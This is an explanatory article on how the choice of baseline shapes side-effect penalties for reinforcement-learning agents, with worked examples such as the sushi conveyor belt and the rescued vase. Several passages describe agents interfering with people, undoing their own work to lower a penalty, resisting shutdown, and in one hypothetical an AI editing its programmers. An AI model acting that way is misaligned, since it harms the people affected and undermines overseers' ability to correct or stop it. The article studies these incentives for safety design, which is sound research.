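# Choice of baseline for measuring side effects

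## What a side-effect penalty measures and why it needs a baseline

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its environment that its task did not call for, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. A general remedy is the side-effect penalty, which lowers the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a reference situation, called the baseline. The baseline can be the world as it was when the agent began, as it would now be had the agent never acted, or as it would be had the agent done nothing for a single step. The choice affects behaviour because a reward-maximising agent responds to everything the penalty counts, including changes the designer never meant to discourage.

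### What a reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalise that, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may cause major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

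The difficulty resembles the frame problem, an old problem in artificial intelligence. A formal description of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, drew the parallel for rewards, which usually cover what to do and omit the much larger space of what not to do. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers anticipate the task part fairly well because they build an agent for a particular task. Most of the errors arise in the environment part, which has to cover everything else that could happen.

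Researchers have given two reasons why a penalty on change in general might be a tolerable stand-in for that missing part. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argued that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. Both reasons concern what is likely, and neither implies that every change is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may well choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste but harms nobody. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher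 who worked on several of these proposals, said on the podcast AXRP that a useful measure of impact probably needs some information about what people value.

Side effects have become a practical problem for agents built on language models. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that the agent's user also lost a year of lecture notes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which the agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests tool-using agents on 201 tasks and counts anything they write outside the user's authorisation as collateral damage. That definition requires someone to specify, for each task, which objects and fields the agent may change. A side-effect penalty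 is meant to work without such a specification.

### The penalised reward

The penalty is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, which describes it fully. The agent chooses an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and the environment moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Most of the work on side effects also assumes a no-op, an action that represents doing nothing for one time step.

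Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · d(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary task reward, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the actual state after the action, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β (λ in some papers) sets how heavily that number is weighted relative to the task reward.

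Two examples from the same paper show what the formula has to achieve. In one, the agent must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, the agent must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Without a penalty, the agent does something irreversible in both cases, but it could complete the first task without breaking the vase. Suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 1 unit of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and the weighted penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 5. The agent then walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs. A hard constraint against making the starting state unreachable would also save the vase, but it would forbid the omelette no matter how large the reward.

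In this scheme, the deviation measure does not distinguish side effects from task effects, which are part of what the task was meant to achieve. It counts eggs broken for the task as well as a vase broken by accident. Only the balance between r and β separates the two. This causes much of the trouble with baselines, because the agent keeps incurring a penalty for the intended results of its work whenever the baseline lacks them.

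The weight β is hard to set. If it is too small, the penalty doesn't restrain the agent, and if it is too large, the agent doesn't do the task. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that this procedure can go straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely, skipping any acceptable values in between.

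### Baseline and deviation measure as separate choices

Amodei and colleagues had already sketched two penalties of this kind. The cruder one measured the distance between the present state and an initial state. The other compared the future under the agent's policy with the future under a hypothetical passive policy, such as a robot standing still. The two penalties use different baselines, and neither sketch specifies how to measure the distance.

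In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues explicitly separated the choice of baseline *s*′ from the choice of deviation measure d. A designer can combine any of the usual baselines with any of the usual measures, although one baseline needs an adjustment to the measure to catch later consequences. When a penalised agent misbehaves, a researcher can hold one component fixed and vary the other to find out which produced the incentive. Earlier proposals did not separate the two, so a fault in the baseline could be mistaken for a fault in the whole idea of penalising impact.

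Later reviews kept the division and added to it. Lindner and colleagues treat the weight as a third design choice. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add the model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The agent can compute two of the three baselines only if it can predict what would have happened without its actions.

### Three deviation measures

All three measures in common use look at what the agent could still do from a state, and the simplest building block is reachability. For two states *x* and *y*, Krakovna and colleagues define

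R(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, E denotes the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γᵣ = 1, the undiscounted case, distance no longer matters and R is simply the highest probability of ever arriving.

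**Unreachability** asks how hard it would be to get from the actual state to the baseline state:

d(*s*; *s*′) = 1 − R(*s*; *s*′)

Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If a task requires an irreversible step, such as cracking an egg, the agent receives the maximum penalty for that step, and the penalty then gives it no reason to avoid further damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

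**Relative reachability** repairs this by looking at all states instead of one. It is the average loss of reachability, over the whole set S of possible states, compared with the baseline:

d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example in which a room holds two vases that can't be mended. The room has four possible states: both intact, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. The baseline is "both intact", from which all four states are reachable, and γᵣ = 1. If the agent breaks vase 1, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only vase 2 broken", so it loses two of the four states and the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses three states and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in either case.

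**Attainable utility** replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, supply the agent with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random and need not include anything the designer cares about. The penalty measures how much the agent's ability to score well on them has changed. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues,

d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(*s*′) − Vᵢ(*s*)|

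where 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary reward functions and Vᵢ(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from state *s* if function *i* were its only goal. Turner and colleagues themselves compare actions: for each auxiliary function they take the difference between the value of the chosen action and the value of the no-op, add up the sizes of these differences, and divide by a scaling term so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. The approach remains in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it, with arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values and a weight that adjusts during operation.

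### Decreases only or absolute change

Relative reachability and attainable utility both take a list of things the agent might be able to achieve, subtract the actual value of each from its baseline value, apply some function f to the difference, and form a weighted sum. Either measure can use either of the functions below, but their original forms differ. Relative reachability uses f(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which penalizes the agent for losing options but not for gaining them. Attainable utility uses the absolute change, f(*z*) = |*z*|, which penalizes both.

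In the two-vase room, suppose the baseline is now "only vase 2 broken" and the actual state is "only vase 1 broken". Compared with the baseline, the agent has lost access to one state and gained access to another, so the decreases-only version gives 1/4 and the absolute version gives 1/2.

Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable with an argument about shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that if it does nothing, its operators will switch it off. A switched-off agent can achieve almost nothing, so the baseline values are very low. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid correction then has more options than the baseline, so a penalty on absolute change discourages hiding, while a penalty on decreases alone does not. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing absolute change also discourages improvements that people would welcome. The argument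 works only if the baseline includes the shutdown, so it depends on the choice of baseline as much as on the penalty function.

Discounting interacts with this choice. Without discounting, a reversible action incurs no penalty because every state remains as reachable as before. Discounting penalizes the action if some states are now further away. In Krakovna's example, an agent breaks a vase that it can repair. Because the repair takes time, states with an intact vase are less reachable than if the agent had walked around it. The results of some experiments on baselines depend on these two settings.

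### What the baseline filters out

If the agent were the only source of change, the comparison would be simple because the agent would have caused any difference from the starting state. But most environments also contain people, other machines and natural processes that change things. A measure that only rewards the agent for keeping its options open gives it the same score whether it destroys a sandwich or somebody eats it, because the options that involved the sandwich are lost either way. The agent therefore scores higher if it takes the sandwich away before the person can eat it.

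The baseline is meant to keep the penalty from counting changes that would have happened anyway. If the sandwich is also gone in the baseline world, its absence adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) write that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that bad outcomes that occur by default are not side effects because the agent did not cause them. Lindner and colleagues also require the baseline to be safe. Doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent that is steering a car. Each of the three baselines is meant to exclude default changes in a different way, and each creates its own unwanted incentive.

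Much of the argument about them uses one toy setting from the 2018 paper. The agent moves on a small grid with a conveyor belt that advances one square after each of the agent's actions. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which doesn't involve the sushi. It can push the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square, but this doesn't shorten its route. In the other version, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to leave the vase off the belt afterwards.

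Three terms describe what can go wrong. *Interference* is when the agent prevents a change it would not have caused, because the penalty would count that change. For example, the agent pushes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. *Offsetting* is when the agent undoes its own earlier effects to return to the baseline, as when it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A *delayed effect* is a consequence that appears some steps after the action that caused it, as when the agent sets an intact vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later.

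## Comparing with the starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. In the notation of the penalized reward, *s*′ₜ = *s*₀ at every time step, so after each action the agent loses β · d(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*₀). This is the only baseline that requires no prediction, because the agent has already observed *s*₀. The agent still has to estimate which states it could reach, as it must under any baseline.

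### A home state

The starting-state baseline comes from research on safe exploration, which studies how an agent can learn by trial and error without ending up in a situation it can't recover from. Many learning algorithms assume that an environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. Few physical systems are ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. The paper compares cautious exploration to skiers avoiding a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

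Their safety condition refers to a home state, *s*₀. The designer sets a safety level δ, such as 0.95, and supposes that someone recalls the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with high enough probability:

E[P(return to *s*₀ after the recall)] ≥ δ

The average runs over the states the agent might be in at the recall and over the models of the environment that it considers possible. A single return policy has to work for all of these models. Suppose the agent has two equally likely maps of a building. The way back from a certain room is through the left door on one map and through the right door on the other, and each door locks behind the agent. Both maps have a way home, but the agent would not know which door to take, so entering the room is unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy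 exists is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute but excludes some safe policies.

If the agent knows how its environment works, this condition limits the average unreachability of the starting state *s*₀. With γᵣ = 1, the reachability of *s*₀ is the highest probability of ever returning to it, so keeping average reachability at δ or above is the same as keeping average unreachability at 1 − δ or below. A side-effect penalty with the starting-state baseline reduces the agent's reward as unreachability increases, instead of setting a limit.

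The second line of work had a more practical motive. When a robot learns by repetition, somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. To save this labour, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for reaching states that are likely at the start of an attempt. For example, when the task was for an arm to push a puck to a goal, the reset reward depended on how far the puck was from its starting place.

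The reset policy also helps the agent avoid actions it may not be able to undo. Before the agent carries out an action, the algorithm estimates how much reward the reset policy would collect afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this figure is the estimated probability of returning to the starting state. When it falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action and starts resetting. A human steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

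In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of human resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. The simulated arm eventually earned the same reward as a conventional learner with half the human resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as a conventional learner and ended with a higher reward. But the method treats all human resets as equally bad, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The agent also has to enter a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it.

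These results apply only partly to side effects. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which concerns harm during learning, from the side-effect problem, which concerns harm that a fully trained agent still has a reason to cause. A training routine needs to undo the task after every attempt, but a household robot that did the same would be useless. The simulations also had no people or other machines acting in them.

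### When the starting state is a good reference

If only the agent's actions change the environment, the agent caused every difference from *s*₀. The world would then have stayed in *s*₀ if the agent had never acted, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. In this case, the penalty for the robot with a vase in its path correctly applies to breaking the vase.

There is also a positive argument for the starting state. Shah and colleagues observe that when a robot arrives in a place where people live or work, those people have already arranged it to suit them. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases in the room, which are all intact. Relatively few ways of moving around the room would have left them that way, so their survival is evidence that Alice cares about them. The same reasoning explains why an arbitrary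 change is more likely to spoil the room than to improve it.

This argument supports treating the starting state as evidence of what people want much more than it supports keeping everything as it was. An experiment in the same paper shows the difference. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, that estimates which preferences of Alice's would best explain the state the robot finds, and adds the inferred reward to the task reward. They compared it with an agent penalized in proportion to the distance between the features of the present state and those of *s*₀. Both agents walked around the vase. In the next test, a toy train moved along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. The agent with the distance penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The agent with inferred preferences left the train alone,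 because no particular train position helped explain what Alice had done.

Inferring preferences also fails in some cases. In one room, the vase was far from any sensible route for Alice but directly on the robot's route. When the algorithm knew where Alice had started, it learned almost nothing about vases, and the robot broke the vase. The cruder distance penalty protected it. Shah and colleagues add that the method would not discover that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because human effort did not put it there.

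Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, since it also uses the starting state as its reference. The toy train is evidence against this, but only for a change that is already happening continuously. A dish that starts full and later becomes permanently empty is a harder case, because the full dish could easily look like something Alice wanted to keep.

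### A world that changes on its own

The conveyor-belt restaurant is such a case. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state in which the sushi still exists. If relative reachability or attainable utility is measured against *s*₀, the penalty rises and stays high, although the agent had nothing to do with the meal. The agent can avoid this penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, which keeps those states within reach. Doing so doesn't lengthen its route to the goal, so it takes away the person's food. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour with both measures.

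A smaller weight β would not prevent it. When interfering costs the agent nothing, any positive weight is enough to tip the choice.

The unreachability measure did not produce interference here because the agent could not return to the exact starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 throughout. A constant penalty has no effect on behaviour, so it could not discourage side effects either.

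Researchers now rarely choose the starting state. By 2021, according to Lindner and colleagues, recent work mainly used the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that estimates the consequences of its actions in imagined situations before it acts. The paper still introduces the starting state as a natural choice, but rejects it because the agent might be penalized for changes it did not cause.

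### A definition of interference

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition. It starts from a default policy π′, such as always taking the no-op, and assumes that the agent should depart from this policy only to complete its task. The test is to take the task away. Set the task reward to zero in every state, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux, which for a side-effect penalty is −β · d. The value of a policy π from the starting state is then

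W(π) = E[Σₖ γᵏ r_aux(*s*ₖ)]

where *s*ₖ is the state after *k* steps. There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int has W(π_int) > W(π′). With the task gone, the agent has no good reason to do anything other than the default, so a higher score for some other policy means that the auxiliary reward itself is pulling the agent away from it.

The definition describes an incentive, which a strong enough task reward may outweigh in practice. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone would welcome the interference. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, a toy train stopped running unless somebody put in a fresh battery. Their algorithm inferred from one missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to keep running, and the robot delivered the next battery even when the task reward did not include the train. With inaction as the default, the inferred reward created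 an interference incentive under the formal definition, even though Alice wanted the train kept running.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the definition with a world of two states, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The agent starts in *x*₀. Action *a* takes it to *x*₁, from which it cannot return, and action *b* leaves it in *x*₀. The default policy always chooses *a*. In the restaurant example, *x*₀ can stand for the world with the sushi uneaten, *x*₁ for the world after the meal, and *b* for holding back the dish.

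Take relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, without discounting reachability. Both states are reachable from *x*₀, but only *x*₁ is reachable from *x*₁. Being in *x*₁ therefore costs

d(*x*₁; *x*₀) = ½ [max(1 − 0, 0) + max(1 − 1, 0)] = ½

per step, before weighting, and staying in *x*₀ costs nothing. Let the ordinary discount factor γ be 0.9. An agent that follows the default policy is in *x*₁ at every step after the start, so

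W(π′) = −(β/2)(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = −4.5β

An agent that always chooses *b* scores 0. The starting-state baseline thus creates an interference incentive for every positive β.

The example was originally meant to show that an agent may interfere even if its auxiliary reward uses no baseline. Suppose the agent earns reward for keeping its options open. At each step it gets credit for how quickly it could complete a future task, whose goal is *x*₀ with probability F(0) and *x*₁ with probability F(1). A goal *k* steps away counts for γᵏ, and an unreachable goal counts for nothing. In *x*₀ the agent's options are worth F(0) + γF(1), because it is already at one goal and one step from the other. In *x*₁ they are worth only F(1).

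The auxiliary reward multiplies these amounts by β(1 − γ) at each step. The starting step is the same for both policies. Over all later steps, the default policy collects γβF(1) and staying in *x*₀ collects γβ[F(0) + γF(1)]. Staying is better exactly when

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.05. The default policy collects 0.45β and the interfering policy 0.855β, almost twice as much. The incentive disappears only if the future task is at least ten times as likely to be *x*₁ as *x*₀. As γ approaches 1, even a slight chance that someone will want *x*₀ is enough to make the agent stay.

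The safe-exploration methods reward the agent for being able to return to the start. This is the special case in which *x*₀ is the only possible future task, so F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0, and the condition holds for every γ. In all these versions, the agent has no information about what would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues supply this information by comparing the agent with one that has followed the default policy since the start. They prove that this removes the incentive in environments without randomness.

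### Comparing with the moment before the action

A variant of the starting-state baseline compares each new state with the state just before the action, so the baseline is *s*′ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ. The penalty counts each change only once, when it happens. Like the starting state, this baseline doesn't require predicting the effects of inaction. It also has some intuitive appeal when doing nothing would be disastrous. If a car is heading for a pedestrian, hitting the person is a much bigger change from the present than braking is, even though the collision would happen by default.

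However, the present state contains no more information about causes than the starting state does. When the person eats the sushi, the penalty still counts the loss. In the two-state world, the default policy now incurs the penalty of ½ only once, on arrival in *x*₁, which raises W(π′) from −4.5β to −0.45β. Staying put still scores 0, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

Alexander Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, finds this baseline attractive but objects that it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. In the starting state, the agent is still running and could do well on almost any auxiliary goal. Letting the shutdown happen would therefore count as one of the largest possible changes in attainable utility, whereas a baseline that already includes the shutdown would not count it as a change.

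Turner's objection seems to apply to the original starting-state baseline too, since the agent was also running at the start. Yet when Krakovna and colleagues gave agents the option to disable an off switch, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline. They suggest that this was because disabling the switch is irreversible. Shutdown ended the episode in that environment, so the agent probably never incurred a penalty for being off, and the result is not evidence against the objection.

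### Clinginess

Turner had already run into interference in 2018 while working on a method called whitelisting, and called it "clinginess". An agent is clingy if it prevents other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. A whitelisting agent is penalized whenever an object changes from one kind of thing into another, such as a vase into a broken vase, unless the change is on an approved list. To detect changes, the agent compares its beliefs about each object at one time step with its beliefs at the next, which is in effect a comparison with the present state. The penalty applies no matter who caused the change.

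In the discussion of *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, one commenter called clinginess the method's most damning failure. A safeguard should at least do no harm when a designer adds it to an agent that already behaves well, but this one would give such an agent a reason to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. Turner illustrated the problem with an agent that cures people of a fatal disease. The survivors go on to break things, and every breakage adds to the agent's penalty, so a clingy agent would probably cure its patients and then put them in stasis.

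Another commenter equated clinginess with an incentive to interfere with irreversible processes and suggested an inaction baseline to avoid it. Turner doubted that this would be enough, because people also react to what the agent does. The cured patients do many things they would not have done had the agent stayed idle, so a comparison with inaction still counts the things they break. The formal definition of 2020 does not cover this kind of clinginess because it removes the task. Without a task, an agent following the default policy cures nobody and gives people nothing to react to. A penalty can therefore create no interference incentive under that definition and still give the agent a reason to control people once it has a task.

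## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The starting-state baseline is fixed, so as the world changes, the penalty also counts meals, breakages and everything else that other people cause. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start, so it changes as the world does.

### Running a second copy of the world

To compute this baseline, the designer starts a second copy of the world in *s*₀. Each time the agent acts in the actual world, the copy advances by one step under the default policy, which usually means that the agent in the copy takes the no-op. In a world without chance events, let I(*s*) be the state that follows *s* when the agent takes the no-op. Then

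*s*′₀ = *s*₀ and *s*′ₜ₊₁ = I(*s*′ₜ)

and after *t* steps the agent loses β · d(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ). After three steps in the conveyor-belt restaurant, the dish in the copy has moved three squares, wherever the real agent has gone in the meantime. The agent's actions don't appear in the formula for *s*′, so it can't reduce the penalty by changing the baseline. It can only change the actual state.

The agent has to predict the world in which it never acted, so it needs a model of what happens when it does nothing. For their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model of this "no-op" action. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues let the agents estimate the baseline from their own experience of taking the no-op. Where an agent had not yet tried it, the estimate assumed that the state would stay the same. On their small grids, this worked about as well as an exact model. But an agent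 that has never waited beside a moving belt predicts that the belt will stand still, so it repeats the mistake of the starting-state baseline until it learns that the belt moves.

The penalty also depends on how much time has passed. The same arrangement of a room can match the inaction baseline at step 3 and differ from it at step 30. This is a problem for standard reinforcement learning, which assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to future reward (the Markov property). Flo's Alignment Newsletter summary of a 2020 post by Krakovna lists two fixes. The designer can pick one state at random from a simulated run of inaction and use it as the baseline throughout, or compute a single penalty at the start by comparing simulated runs of the agent's policy and of inaction. Krakovna added that the single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, whereas the random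 pick requires only predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

### A machine that nobody switched on

The first version of this idea, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), was more literal. It compared the world in which an AI is running with the world in which it was never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein were concerned about a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, which might rearrange the planet to achieve it. Their objective, U = *u* − μR, has the same form as the penalized reward, with μ as the weight. They put an upper limit on the ordinary goal *u* but none on the impact penalty R, so that no amount of success could outweigh a large enough impact penalty.

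The comparison only makes sense if there is some chance that the AI stays off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which very occasionally interrupts it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI compares its predictions given X with its predictions given ¬X. The interruption can be extremely rare, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

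The two worlds always differ in some detail, if only in the positions of atoms, so the proposal describes each world *w* by a long list of coarse variables, V_w. The examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the full list might run to billions. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values:

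R = max over *w* of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Suppose the list had only one entry, whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down. If the chance of closing up is 0.5 without the AI and 0.9 with it, then R is 0.4. The AI works from its own estimates, so nobody has to measure the variables.

Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box so that people don't notice it is active, and any visible difference between the worlds comes from its decisions rather than its existence. Later work mostly uses a baseline in which the agent is present but idle, instead of absent. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two baselines differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

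This early proposal gives the agent a strong incentive to imitate the comparison world. Suppose the box also contains a chatbot that answers questions whenever the AI is off. The AI can then minimize its impact by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which makes it useless. To avoid this, Armstrong and Levinstein compare only worlds that share a specified good result. For example, the AI might recommend one of a thousand stocks, with a random selector doing so when the AI is off. A year later, people can announce whether the recommended stock beat all the others. The AI then has to keep its impact low relative to a world in which the random selector happened to pick the winner, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty doesn't count the AI's useful effect because the comparison world includes it too.

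Another of their schemes uses two AIs and penalizes each only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. Suppose the two have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, with one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. In worlds where only one AI is on, the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little effect and incurs little penalty. When both are on, the laser hits. The scheme depends on keeping each AI from finding out that the other is on.

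### Why interference disappears

In the restaurant, the person eats the sushi both in the actual world and in the copy where the agent never acted. Neither world can then reach a state in which the sushi still exists, so losing those states adds nothing to the penalty. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, it makes the two worlds differ.

In the two-state world from the previous section, *x*₀ is the world with the sushi uneaten, *x*₁ is the world after the meal, and the default policy leads from *x*₀ to *x*₁. The baseline is now *x*₁ at every step after the start. An agent that follows the default policy is also in *x*₁, so it receives no penalty, whereas under the starting-state baseline its penalty was 4.5β. If relative reachability counts absolute changes, an agent that stays in *x*₀ receives a penalty of ½ per step, before weighting, because it has kept an option that is lost in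 the baseline. If the measure counts only decreases and does not discount, staying in *x*₀ also has no penalty, so the measure neither encourages nor discourages interference.

If there are no chance events, an agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the copy. Under the usual measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility), a state's deviation from itself is 0 and no deviation is negative. The default policy therefore gets the lowest possible penalty, and no other policy can do better when there is no task.

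Krakovna and colleagues proved the corresponding result in 2020 for an agent that earns reward for being able to complete future tasks. They imagine two agents heading for the goal of a future task, one starting from the actual state *s* and the other from the baseline state *s*′. Whichever arrives first waits, and the reward comes only when both are there. If the goal is *n* steps from *s* and *n*′ steps from *s*′, the reward arrives after the larger number of steps, and its value is

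γ^max(*n*, *n*′) = min(V(*s*), V(*s*′))

where V(*s*) = γⁿ is what the future task would be worth from *s* alone. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps from the agent is worth 0.73. If the same goal is five steps away in the copy, the agent gets credit for only 0.59. It gains nothing from being better placed than the default policy would have left it, and it loses credit if it is worse placed.

The proof follows from that ceiling. For every possible goal and at every time step, the credit is at most V(*s*′). An agent that follows the default policy has *s* = *s*′, so it reaches the ceiling every time. Adding up over all goals and all steps, with the same weights for every policy, gives

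W(π) ≤ W(π′)

for any policy π, where W is the value in the absence of a task reward and π′ is the default policy. That is exactly the condition for having no interference incentive. In the two-state world with equally likely future tasks, the default policy still collects 0.45β after the starting step, but the value of staying in *x*₀ drops from 0.855β to 0.405β.

This reward is closely related to the relative reachability penalty. For each goal, that penalty is max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ), which equals γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). The first term depends only on the copy, which the agent can't affect, so reducing the penalty is the same as increasing the credit.

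The proposition does not extend to environments with chance events, where two copies of the world can diverge even if the agent is idle in both. It also does not rule out clinginess once the agent has a task. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article about agents designed to avoid large side effects, gives an extreme case. An AI carries out its task and edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. It could also build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather.

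The baseline can also filter out too much. It is meant to remove changes that would have happened without the agent, but these include changes the agent causes when a backup would otherwise have caused them. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each calculates that if it had done nothing, the other would have done almost exactly the same work. Both therefore estimate their own impact as close to zero, even if together they transform the world. Stuart Armstrong, who first noticed the problem, had encountered a version of it in the never-switched-on proposal. If the start signal fails, people will probably try again, so the baseline world will soon contain the AI too.

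### How a rescued vase becomes a cost

The same comparison leads to offsetting. In the vase version of the conveyor belt, the agent rescues the vase and collects its reward, while the vase in the copy falls off the end and breaks. The agent caused this difference, so the penalty includes it at every later step.

Krakovna and colleagues used a reward of 50 and an episode of 20 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the weighted penalty is 1 point for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and ignore discounting. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 4. Instead, the agent takes it off the belt at step 2 and collects 50 points. If it then leaves the vase safe, the worlds differ for 17 steps, from step 4 to step 20, and the agent ends with 33 points. If it returns the vase two steps later to the square it came from, the vase breaks at step 6, so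 the worlds differ only at steps 4 and 5 and the agent ends with 48 points.

The gap widens as the episode gets longer:

| What the agent does | Total after 20 steps | Total after 40 steps | Total after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it safe | 33 | 13 | −7 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The agent receives the reward once but the penalty at every step. By step 60, an agent that kept the vase safe would have scored higher by ignoring its task. Discounting limits the total penalty but may not help much. With γ = 0.99, a permanent mismatch penalized at 1 point per step has a discounted total of 100 points from the time it begins, which is twice the reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a baseline that penalizes the effects of each action only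 once, instead of the inaction baseline.

Reducing the penalty's weight doesn't solve the problem. At a tenth of the weight, the agent's total after 20 steps is still higher for putting the vase back (49.8) than for keeping it safe (48.3). A larger reward doesn't help either, because the agent has already collected it in both cases and can't lose it by breaking the vase. An agent that interferes with the sushi might stop if its task gave it something better to do, but an agent that offsets has already finished its task and has nothing else to do.

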